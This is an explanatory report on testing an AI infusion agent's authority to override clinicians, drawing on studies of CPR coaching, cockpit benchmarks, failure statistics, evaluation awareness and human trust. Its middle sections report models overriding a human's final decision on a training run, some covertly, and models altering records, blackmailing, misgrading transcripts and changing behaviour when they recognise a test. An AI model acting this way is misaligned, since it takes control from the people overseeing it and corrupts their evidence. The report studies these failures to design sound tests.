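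A hundred pairs is also a small test. With 2 false overrides in 100 cases, B's actual rate of false overrides is probably somewhere between 0.6% and 7%. In the first calculation, the share of B's overrides that are right would then be between 13% at the lowest rate and 1% at the highest, a range that includes the threshold for a hold. More pairs would narrow these ranges if they differ in substance. If the committee writes ten scenarios and produces the rest by changing names and weights, it may learn little more than it would from the ten alone.

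### Tests in which the agent should always act

In 2026 *JAMA Internal Medicine* published a study of ChatCPR, an AI agent that coaches bystanders through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) after someone's heart has stopped. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes how the researchers first tested popular models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on simulated emergencies. These ranged from drowning to a collapse while jogging, with patients from toddlers to elderly people. The researchers scored the models' instructions against one checklist of basic steps, such as where to press on the chest and how fast, and another of more advanced steps, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions.

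They then built ChatCPR from dispatchers' training materials, corrected the failures they had seen in the models, and compared it with human dispatchers on recordings of 12 real emergency calls.

| | Basic steps | Advanced steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Popular models, simulated calls | 90% on average (79% to 97%) | 70% on average (61% to 75%) |
| ChatCPR, simulated calls | 100% | 100% |
| Dispatchers, 12 real calls | 85% | 63% |
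| ChatCPR, the same 12 calls | 100% | 99% |

ChatCPR's perfect score on the simulated calls is weak evidence, because the researchers had designed the agent to fix failures in those same scenarios. The real calls are a better test, since they came from a separate set and the comparison was blind. John Ayers, one of the study's leaders, writes in Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR* that the agent missed only one item, when it asked about a patient's responsiveness and breathing in the wrong order.

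The comparison favoured ChatCPR in some ways. The dispatchers handled live calls under stress, while ChatCPR worked from recordings in which the callers were reacting to someone else. No bystander received its instructions, and the checklists measured adherence to guidelines, not survival. The researchers call for trials in real emergencies, with human oversight and links to existing emergency services.

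Dispatchers had already given CPR instructions in all 12 calls, so the agent did not have to work out whether a dispatcher was wrong to withhold them. The scores are therefore not evidence of how well it judges when to override someone. An agent that began coaching CPR on every call, including calls about fainting or a seizure, could have scored just as well.

A matched pair of simulated calls would test what the study left out. In both, the dispatcher tells the caller to wait for the ambulance. In the first call, the patient's heart has stopped, but he gasps every few seconds, which people can mistake for breathing. In the second, the patient is breathing steadily after a seizure. An agent with the authority to take over should interrupt the first call and stay silent on the second.

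An earlier experiment by Birkun varied how clear the emergency was. According to *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a systematic review, he gave Microsoft's New Bing chatbot one scenario in which the victim was clearly not breathing and another in which the bystander was unsure. In the uncertain case, the chatbot failed to ask for the address in five of ten runs. But again, neither scenario included a human decision for the chatbot to overrule.

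Trials in simulated cockpits have the same limitation. In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models the job of the pilot who watches the instruments and operates the aircraft's systems while another pilot flies. The 73 tasks come from the emergency procedures of two light aircraft and include restarting the engine of a Cessna 172S in flight. The model reads instruments and sets controls such as the fuel selector, and the simulated engine restarts only if the model has met the right conditions.

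A run counted as a success only if the model reached every goal without breaking a safety rule at any point, so correcting a violation later did not erase it. Override tests need the same scoring standard. An agent controlling an infusion pump that briefly triples a dose has put the patient at risk, even if it restores the right rate before the run ends.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4% of tasks. A committee that ran each staged case once would miss this inconsistency. Across the 12 models, two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs achieved the critical result, such as a running engine, but left another required step undone. Only 20 failed solely because the model broke a safety rule. The models had no access to the procedures or a checklist, so an agent with the aircraft's handbook might do better.

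Different models made some of the same kinds of mistakes because they justified actions with reasons that sound plausible for aircraft in general but conflict with the handbook for that aircraft. A hospital that uses one vendor's agent to check another's could likewise find that both make the same mistakes.

Yuan and colleagues accepted a task only if a program that did nothing would score zero on it. This rule makes sense for testing emergency procedures, but it excludes every case in which the right response is to do nothing. The model also had no power to block the flying pilot's decisions.

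Work on nuclear control rooms has also mostly treated the agent as an adviser. *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (2025) used language-model agents to support operators' emergency decisions in a simplified simulated power plant. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) connected GPT-4o to 31 live measurements. The model correctly attributed a zero power reading to fully inserted control rods rather than a fault, and it recommended a step-by-step procedure to the operator. *NuHF Claw* (2026) proposes safety gates around an agent and argues that giving it unrestricted authority would erode the operator's authority. None of these cockpit and control-room studies tests an agent's authority over people.

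### Tests in which the agent should not act

Safety researchers have built tests for the opposite failure, in which an agent uses its access against the people it works for. The best-known example is Anthropic's agentic misalignment study of June 2025. It found leading models taking harmful actions in fictional scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). Blandfort and Pawar drew on the same scenarios.

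An agent that lets a person die to protect its own goal is abusing its access, which is different from misjudging an emergency. The results also come from older models, and Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests with its newer ones.

The 2026 follow-up contains a scenario much closer to override authority. An agent works on a fictional research project at an AI company and has objected to a planned training run on ethical grounds. The project leader has heard the objection and told the agent that the decision to go ahead is final. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and counted how often the agent stopped or altered the training run anyway.

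Most of these interventions were open. Claude Opus 4.6 overrode the decision and told the team in 13 of its 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 10, GPT-5.5 in 7 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and concealed it in 11. The only other model to act secretly was Kimi K2.6, in one run. A committee should count the open interventions as failures too. If the hospital has allowed the infusion agent only to warn, the agent exceeds its authority by locking the pump, even if it explains why.

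Lynch and colleagues caution against reading these figures as general rates. They deliberately searched for situations in which models fail and refined this one mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they did not find the situations in which it fails. Twenty runs are too few to rank the models. A simulated workplace also never perfectly matches a real one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test.

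In another scenario, the same model failed in opposite ways. GPT-5.5 assisted the founder of a company that was closing down, and the files suggested that he was hiding a payment to himself from his investors. It altered company records in his favour in 13 of 20 runs. In a separate run, it recognised the problem, passed his private information to a lawyer, and later warned the investors after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues think it should have refused to help any further. Averaging such runs would hide both failures. The scenario also shows why testers have to decide in advance whose orders to stop count, since here the person giving that order was the one doing wrong.

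Their study also gives a reason to be careful about choosing a grader. Many such tests, including theirs, use a language model to grade the recordings. Lynch and colleagues gave various models transcripts in which an agent had refused an instruction on ethical grounds and asked whether the agent had complied. The right answer was always no. When they added to the prompt that a "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of cases, compared with 27.8% without that addition.

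With a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7% even with the sentence in place, but the model usually declined to give a usable answer. Under the original definition, with the sentence included, GPT-5.5 was wrong in only 11.1% of cases. The transcripts involved causes that Claude models tend to defend, so the comparison between vendors may not hold elsewhere. For the infusion agent, the committee can avoid most of the problem by scoring obedience from the pump's log, which records whether the agent released the block.

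### Agents that never reach the decision

An agent may do no harm in a test only because it never reaches the decision. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) examined this in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, using 94 conflicts in which a model had to either do something harmful or give up its assigned goal. They placed each conflict in a simulated mailbox and varied how much of it the model had to discover for itself.

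| What the model had to do | Runs that ended in the harmful action |
| --- | --- |
| Choose, with the facts and the harmful option spelled out | 45.3% |
| Work out from the open messages which action would protect the goal | 25.4% |
| Find the messages first, then work out the action | 2.8% |

The 2.8% rate of harmful action in the hardest version is low partly because the model rarely settled the conflict. It never settled it either way in 84% of runs. Of the 16% in which it did, roughly one in six ended in harm. A more capable agent that found the messages every time could therefore cause harm in more than 2.8% of runs.

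Jaipersaud and Creager tested only one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is older and smaller than the products a hospital would consider, so the rates they found may not apply to those products. But their method works with any model, and two of their other results are relevant to designing a staged emergency.

The form of the answer affected how often the model chose harm. When the model had all the facts in a single prompt and described its next step in a sentence, it chose harm 47.8% of the time. When it had to issue the same step as a command to a tool, the rate was 73.8%. This is another reason to test the infusion agent on a pump instead of asking it to describe what it would do.

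The model also chose harm more readily when it judged the goal to be more important. The goals in the experiment ranged from avoiding short delays to preventing deaths. An infusion agent in an emergency has a goal near the top of that range, which might make it more willing to overrule a doctor. The false emergencies in the matched pairs need equally high stakes, or the test will miss this effect.

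*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) had already distinguished agents that held back from a risky action from agents that never got far enough to face the choice. It tested seven models on 356 tasks with real software tools, and the models failed 35% to 49% of the tasks before reaching anything risky, often because they could not navigate a website or log in. When they did reach the risky point, DeepSeek-R1 behaved unsafely in 63% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 in 49%. Over all the tasks, the rates would be about 32% and 30%, and the two models would look almost equally safe because DeepSeek-R1 got stuck more often.

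The same thing can distort a test with matched pairs. Suppose an infusion agent fails to open the chart in 40 of 100 pairs, lets both orders through each time, and judges the other 60 pairs perfectly. Its score of 40% missed overrides and no false ones would make it look cautious, though it has shown sound restraint in only 60 pairs. If a software update later fixes its access to the chart, it will start making decisions in cases like the other 40, and the hospital will have no results on how it makes them.

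## How far simulated results predict real emergencies

Suppose the infusion agent gets through 300 staged emergencies without a mistake. Its true failure rate is unlikely to be zero, and the committee needs to know how high it could be. If the agent fails with probability *p* in each case and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%, which is very close to 3/*n*. So 300 clean cases put the bound near 1%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean cases.

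A published score of 0% means little without the number of trials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. If the 0% came from 50 independent cases, Astra's true rate could be about 6%, and if it came from 5,000, about 0.06%. Either would be a large improvement on 48%, but only the second would reassure a hospital. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also states that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

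A few hundred trials will also almost always miss a rare failure. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 cybersecurity runs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. At that rate, 300 runs would have less than a 1% chance of including one.

### Repeated scenarios

The committee will probably write 30 emergencies and run each ten times, rather than write 300 different ones. An agent that handles a scenario correctly once will tend to do so again, so the runs are not independent. The usual correction is to divide the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5.

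| How the 300 clean runs are divided | Independent trials they are worth | Upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 scenarios, one run each | 300 | 1% |
| 60 scenarios, five runs each | 100 | 3% |
| 30 scenarios, ten runs each | 55 | 5.5% |
| 10 scenarios, 30 runs each | 19 | about 15% |

Running the same 30 scenarios more times hardly helps, because even unlimited runs would give only as much information as 60 independent trials. The committee should write new scenarios instead. It also cannot estimate the correlation between runs of the same scenario if the agent has not failed in any run. It could estimate the correlation from the failures of an earlier version of the agent, or assume the worst and count the 30 scenarios as 30 trials, which gives an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate.

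The number of clean trials needed depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With the harms assumed earlier, a veto is worthwhile if the agent blocks fewer than about 0.48% of safe orders, and about 630 clean independent trials would support that. For patients in shock, the earlier example put the harm of a needless veto at 1,000 units instead of 10. If dangerous orders are as rare among these patients as elsewhere, a veto is worthwhile only if the agent blocks fewer than about 1 safe order in 21,000. The committee would then need about 63,000 clean trials, a hundred times as many as for most of the ward's orders.

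### Very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before the hospital did. The software that flies an aircraft may have to fail less than once in a billion ten-hour flights. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that just met this standard would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

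Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut, in which engineers remove faults one by one and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as researchers removed the first six faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the standard once 23 faults were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. They argue that adding a second program to check the first does not solve the problem either, because no feasible experiment can show that the two fail independently at such low failure rates.

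Their calculations give shorter test times for a system that acts rarely. The flight software takes in data ten times a second, and it could fail on any input. If a system had only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 1.3 years, and with one input a month it would be 16 days. An emergency override is closer to these systems. But the infusion agent might need two minutes for each case, so 30,000 cases would take 1,000 hours of computing. The hospital could spread that over many machines, but it would be much harder to write 30,000 different emergencies and have someone decide the right answer to each.

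*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock use the zero-failure formula to calculate that a developer would have to drive a car 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Real cars will sometimes kill someone, and measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Measuring a safer car's death rate to the same precision would take even longer, because there would be fewer deaths to count.

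Littlewood and Strigini, also writing in 1993, put the same limit more intuitively. If a system has run for a certain time without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. So after 300 emergencies without a failure, the committee could expect only about a 50% chance of getting through the next 300 without one. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

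### Adding other evidence

All these results assume that failure-free operation is the only evidence. In an exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini says he thinks Kalra and Paddock are right if accident-free driving is the only evidence and neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Bayesian methods let an assessor start with her existing beliefs about the system and update them with each new result, so design reviews, simulations and field records can all count.

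Suppose another hospital has run the same agent through 1,000 emergency orders without a mistake, and the committee has its own 300 runs, worth 55 independent trials. If the committee counts the other hospital's record in full, the upper bound on the agent's error rate falls from 5.5% to about 0.3%. If it counts each of those orders as a tenth of a trial, because that hospital treats different patients, the bound is 1.9%. The bound depends more on this discount, which is a matter of judgement, than on anything in the committee's own test.

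Prior evidence can also support the belief that a system has no fault of a certain kind. For example, a short, fixed rule might stop any heparin rate above a set maximum. Engineers who have checked the code are 90% sure that it never blocks a permitted rate. If they are wrong, it wrongly blocks one order in 1,000. Before any testing, the expected failure rate is therefore 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 test orders with no wrongful blocks, it falls to about 1 in 25,000, much lower than the upper bound of 3 in 1,000 that the test alone could support.

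But most of that reassurance comes from the 90% confidence assumed before the test. Engineers can justify that figure for a few lines of code if they have examined every path through them. Nobody can yet inspect a large language model that way, so a committee that starts out 90% sure of one is mostly assuming its conclusion. Bayesian methods answer Kalra and Paddock best when the system is simple or has a long record in closely similar conditions.

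### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

The arithmetic also assumes that the agent acts in a staged case as it would on the ward. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could break this assumption. An agent that suspects the patient is fictional might let orders through because it expects to be marked down for overreaching, or block them freely because nobody can get hurt. The committee would not know whether its error rates were too high or too low.

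Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three ways. The simplest is to show a model a record of an interaction and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models, using 413 test records and 333 records of real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models.

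Such a score measures what a model can recognise when asked, which may be more than it notices unprompted. Li and colleagues also have to assume that the models answer honestly. The models also made mistakes in both directions. When six of them judged records of real coding sessions, they called the session a test in about half of their answers. An agent on the ward could likewise mistake a real patient in shock for an exercise.

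The second method is to read the model's written reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that test awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. OpenAI has since described a rise in reasoning about grading and oversight across alignment tests, capability tests and games. It calls such reasoning "metagaming" and does not regard it as harmful in itself. The Astra system card distinguishes it from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the test result.

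How often models state that they are being tested varies greatly with the test. Li and colleagues report that the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports a rate of 10% to 15% in behavioural audits of the same model, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested how models respond to hints about a user's preferences and found a rate below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. A vendor's figure from its own tests is therefore weak evidence of how often the infusion agent would recognise the committee's tests.

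A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is also weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. The third method is to look for a signal of test recognition in the model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found such a signal in all six open models they examined, although at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. Across prompts, the strength of the signal had almost no relation to what the model wrote, with correlations below 0.19.

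Models' awareness of being tested has begun to affect safety testing. Heidari and colleagues recount that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because the model said so often that it was aware of being tested that the results would not be reliable. In September 2026 Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that Astra had stated such awareness much more than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and that Apollo Research therefore doubted the value of its tests of Astra.

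### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test without acting differently. To check, researchers weaken the model's internal signal of that recognition while it is working and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from its operator, while other results hardly changed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing signals linked to fake or suspicious content made the model less likely to say it was being tested and increased misaligned behaviour.

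Anthropic offers another explanation for its result. The model may recognise attempted misuse partly by noticing that something looks fake. If so, suppressing that signal would also make the model worse at spotting real misuse, and the experiment would be weaker evidence of how it behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

Other studies found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found that only five of 25 models complied with harmful requests at rates that differed by more than one percentage point between the two conditions. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that stated awareness had limited effect on behaviour. Models often recognise a test without saying so, however, and this second finding does not show whether unstated awareness affects behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language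 Models* (2026) describes a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. A high score on EvalDetectBench is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's test results are misleading.

These experiments show that evaluation awareness can distort results in some models, particularly when a request is plainly harmful. None of them gave an agent the power to overrule a doctor, so the size and direction of any effect on the infusion agent are unknown.

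The committee could check whether signs of a test change the agent's decisions by writing two versions of each case with the same right answer. One would contain obvious signs of a test, such as a patient called John Doe with a perfectly round weight, and the other would use a real patient's chart with the name removed. If the agent blocks different orders in the two versions, its staged results are suspect. Matching decisions would offer some reassurance, though the agent may have recognised both versions as tests. Adding realistic details may not help much, because *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in simulated workplaces depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked.

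### Replaying real cases

Real records lack many of these signs. OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having a new model write it again. A later OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, simulated real use to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. For misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of 11 categories. It was also closer than an estimate from deliberately difficult prompts in all four categories where the researchers could compare the two. Models showed signs of awareness that they were being tested about as often in the simulation as in real use.

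This comparison is the most direct evidence that a test can predict behaviour outside the test, but it covers only a few categories of misbehaviour in ordinary use. It does not show that a simulation can predict what an agent will do in an emergency that almost never happens.

A hospital can also test the agent on last year's infusion orders. It restores each chart to the moment the doctor placed the order, connects the agent to a test pump, and records whether the agent steps in. Incident reports can supply some of the cases, but they mostly describe orders that someone should have stopped. People rarely report a risky dose of noradrenaline that saved the patient, so the committee has to search the ordinary records for such cases.

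A replay also becomes unreliable once the agent acts. If it blocks an order that went through in reality, the chart doesn't show what the nurse would have said or how the patient would have fared without the drug. Replays can therefore test the agent's first decision well, but not how it responds to a countermand or returns control. Even the restored record carries traces of where it came from. Li and colleagues used a new model to rewrite up to nine messages at the end of real conversations, and the identity of the original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in whether judges took the conversations for tests.

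### Emergencies that nobody staged

Every bound so far applies only to the kinds of emergency in the test. Extending it to other kinds requires what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call "situation-generalization", the assumption that behaviour in some situations carries over to the others that matter. They think most benchmarks depend on this assumption. Suppose the committee's scenarios cover the kinds that make up 90% of real emergencies, and enough trials without a failure have put the failure rate on those below 1%. If the agent fails every time on the remaining 10%, its overall failure rate could be almost 11%, and more trials on the tested kinds would never reveal this.

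The committee can use the hospital's records to estimate what share of future emergencies will be of a kind not yet recorded there. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, divides the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once by the number of recorded cases. If the hospital has recorded 200 emergencies and 12 of them were the only one of their kind, about 6% of future emergencies will be of a new kind. The estimate depends on how finely the committee sorts emergencies into kinds, and it fails if the ward changes, for example by opening a burns unit.

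The main way to expose the agent to unplanned cases is to run it silently alongside live operations, with no authority over the pump. During a silent run, the hospital can count the lookalike orders. The run also includes network faults, missing patient weights and half-finished notes that no one would think to write into a scenario.

Collecting real orders is slow. A ward with two noradrenaline orders for shock a week would need almost three years to collect 300, and about 600 years to collect the 63,000 that might be needed to justify giving the agent a veto for those patients. A thousand wards could collect the 63,000 in about seven months, if they all used the same version of the agent and someone judged each order independently.

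### Updates and changed equipment

The vendor may well replace the model before those seven months are over. As Strigini's condition implies, a clean record applies only to the version that produced it. Even if the new model is better on average, it may block an order that the old one handled correctly, so the hospital has to retest before the ward starts using the update.

Retesting needs many cases to detect a change in error rates reliably. If an update doubles the rate of false overrides from 2% to 4%, the hospital needs about 1,140 independent cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With 100 cases for each, it would usually miss the change. Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number needed, but the hospital should keep some cases that the vendor has never seen and so could not have used to repair the agent.

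To compare old and new versions of an agent, a hospital should run them side by side rather than rely on published scores. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. The card's figures for older models may also come from later versions of those models than the ones first released. Less than three weeks after publication, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. It also updated some of its alignment tests and ran Astra again on the new versions. A hospital should likewise rerun its current agent whenever it revises its own scenarios.

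Tools and prompts need the same treatment as models. A new laboratory system might report potassium in different units, or a pump update might delay readings by 30 seconds, and either could change the agent's decisions even though the model is the same. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, removing instructions that told the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated its awareness of tests. A prompt edit that looks harmless could therefore change both what the agent does and how far its test results can be trusted.

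The hospital can record the exact model, prompt, tools and pump software behind each result and rerun the scenarios when any of them changes. But five components with two versions each make 32 combinations, too many to test in full every time. The hospital will have to run a short set of cases after small changes and the full set after large ones, and it will sometimes misjudge how large a change is.

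## How people respond when a machine takes charge

How much harm reaches patients also depends on how nurses and doctors respond to the infusion agent. A nurse who assumes that every hold is right will cancel good orders, and one who assumes that every hold is a false alarm will confirm the heparin error. The medication-safety committee could use a short questionnaire to ask staff how much they trust the agent, or how readily they trust machines in general. But people may act differently from what they report, especially in an emergency, and their trust may have little to do with how well the agent works.

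### A robot in a staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) ran the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. A robot guided each participant through a building, and then the researchers set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. Half of the participants had seen the robot guide them badly a few minutes earlier, when it went to the wrong room or travelled in circles, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute. All 26 participants followed the robot in the emergency.

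By the formula for failure-free trials, up to 11% of people might still refuse to follow such a robot, or up to 21% of those who had seen it perform badly. In further trials the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in, which was safe. *In emergencies, should you trust a robot?* (2016) reports recruiting 42 volunteers, most of them college students, so these further trials were very small, with at most 16 participants.

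The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers offered. Participants may have realised they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Young university students may also trust technology more than other people do. The researchers could stop people from following the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency, and some people followed it even then.

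People seem less forgiving in other settings. Computerworld reports that when the team removed the emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) also describes earlier experiments in which a single mistake greatly reduced trust. How nurses treat the agent on a quiet afternoon may therefore be a poor guide to how they will treat it when a patient collapses.

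In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner (2020) tested a similar situation with 480 people online, in a simulated office with a 40-second countdown. For half of them, the robot had first taken a needless figure-of-eight route to a meeting room. In the emergency, either one robot led the person towards an exit or a series of stationary robots pointed the way. Some participants also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction. The table shows how many followed the robot.

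| | No crowd, no earlier mistake | No crowd, earlier mistake | Crowd, no earlier mistake | Crowd, earlier mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One robot leads | 75% | 60% | 45% | 12% |
| Stationary robots point | 27% | 19% | 2% | 3% |

When there was no crowd, the earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed the leading robot by 15 percentage points. With about 60 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. When a crowd ran the other way, the reduction was 33 points. People may overlook a machine's mistakes mainly when they have nobody else to follow, as in the staged fire. A nurse alone at night is in a similar position, and having a colleague to call may do more to help her question the agent than a reminder of its past errors would.

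The way a robot guided people affected whether they followed it at least as much as its past performance did. With no crowd and no earlier mistake, 75% of people followed a robot that moved with them, while 27% followed robots that stood and pointed to the same exit. None of these participants faced smoke or a physical robot, so the percentages may not apply to a real building. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* describes newer experiments in a physical building, with nearly 70 participants by 2023.

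### An AI emergency operator

In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) put an AI model in charge of untrained people giving first aid. Each of 25 students and staff at an American university entered a cubicle where a mannequin was bleeding from a deep shoulder wound. A phone rang, and ChatGPT, acting as the emergency operator, gave spoken instructions. Trained evaluators later scored the first aid from 1 to 5.

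ChatGPT gave a command in 74% of its turns, while the participants never gave one and rarely asked questions. Its instructions varied between sessions. It told 96% of participants to press on the wound but only 72% to keep pressing. It told about half to reposition the victim's body and a fifth to use or look for a tourniquet, either of which can do harm in the wrong situation. A few turns after one participant reported that the bleeding was not slowing down, ChatGPT told her that emergency services were on the way and said goodbye. She scored 2 for first aid and said afterwards that ChatGPT "gave good advice".

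Five of the 25 participants controlled the bleeding. On a trust scale from 5 to 25, those five gave ChatGPT an average of 18.0, and the 20 who failed gave it 18.6. The individual scores in the paper give a correlation of −0.17 between first-aid performance and trust. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be from −0.53 to +0.24, so the study rules out a strong positive link but not a weak one.

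Similar trust in the two groups does not by itself show poor judgement, because ChatGPT gave both groups mostly the same instructions. The fairly high level of trust is more worrying, because four out of five people had failed to stop the bleeding. Participants had no training to help them judge the advice, and they got no feedback during the exercise on how well they were doing. Grace and colleagues therefore recommend real-time feedback on performance.

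The study did not compare the AI operator with a human operator or written instructions, so it cannot show that people trust an AI operator too much compared with other sources of help. It used an old model, and some participants may have known more about first aid than others. Nurses know far more about infusions than these participants knew about bleeding, and might spot bad advice sooner. Committee members who watch a vendor's demonstration may be in a weaker position, since a fluent agent can impress them before anyone has checked its decisions.

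### An agent that acts without approval

The robot and the emergency operator gave directions that people could have refused. *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined an agent that took a decision away from the person in charge. Thirty people each led two software robots in a search-and-rescue game. RescueBot searched on its own, while HelperBot went where the person sent it. After about four minutes, RescueBot ordered HelperBot to assist it without first asking the person.

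RescueBot then promised all participants that it would do better. For half of them, it also lowered its autonomy, recommending actions instead of announcing them, and offered a button to stop it from working with HelperBot. Participants answered a trust questionnaire three times.

| Average trust score | Promise only | Promise and lower autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before RescueBot acted without approval | 66.3 | 63.8 |
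| Just afterwards | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| At the end of the game | 58.8 | 55.1 |

Trust fell further after both attempts to repair it, and the two declines did not differ by a statistically significant amount. With 15 people in each group, the experiment would usually miss a difference in recovery of less than about 8.5 points, so the offer could have modestly helped or hindered recovery. Kroon suggests that the button may have reminded people of what RescueBot had done and given them one more thing to manage. The game also slowed down badly as it went on, which may have lowered trust in both groups.

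Nine of the 15 people who had the button used it to stop RescueBot from calling on HelperBot, but eight of those nine later lifted the ban at least once, so people's actions did not simply follow their falling trust scores. Some participants did not mind what RescueBot had done. One in the promise-only group said that the robots "acted and performed 100% on my decisions". Staff may therefore fail to notice when an agent exceeds its authority, so the hospital needs to check its logs for this rather than rely on complaints.

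An apology can also lead people to trust a machine too much. Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested apologies and promises from a robot that had made a mistake, and concluded that a well-timed statement can persuade people to follow such a robot, even though the statement doesn't make it any better at finding exits. If the infusion agent apologises for a needless veto and the nurses forgive it, the committee still has to count the veto as a false override.

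### Automation bias and ignored alarms

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. A nurse shows it if she cancels a sound order because the agent blocked it, or misses a wrong dose because the agent raised no alarm. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) gives the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian while its backup operator was streaming a television show.

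Explaining an agent's decision does not always make people less likely to accept its mistakes. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants directed a convoy of three vehicles with help from an agent that sometimes recommended the wrong route. The researchers measured complacency by how often participants accepted the agent's bad advice. When participants knew about only their current route, seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent, but additional information that created ambiguity made them more complacent. When they had information about both routes, seeing the reasoning made little difference. The hospital would have to test any explanation it shows beside a hold, since an extra line of laboratory results could make a nurse more likely to accept a mistaken hold.

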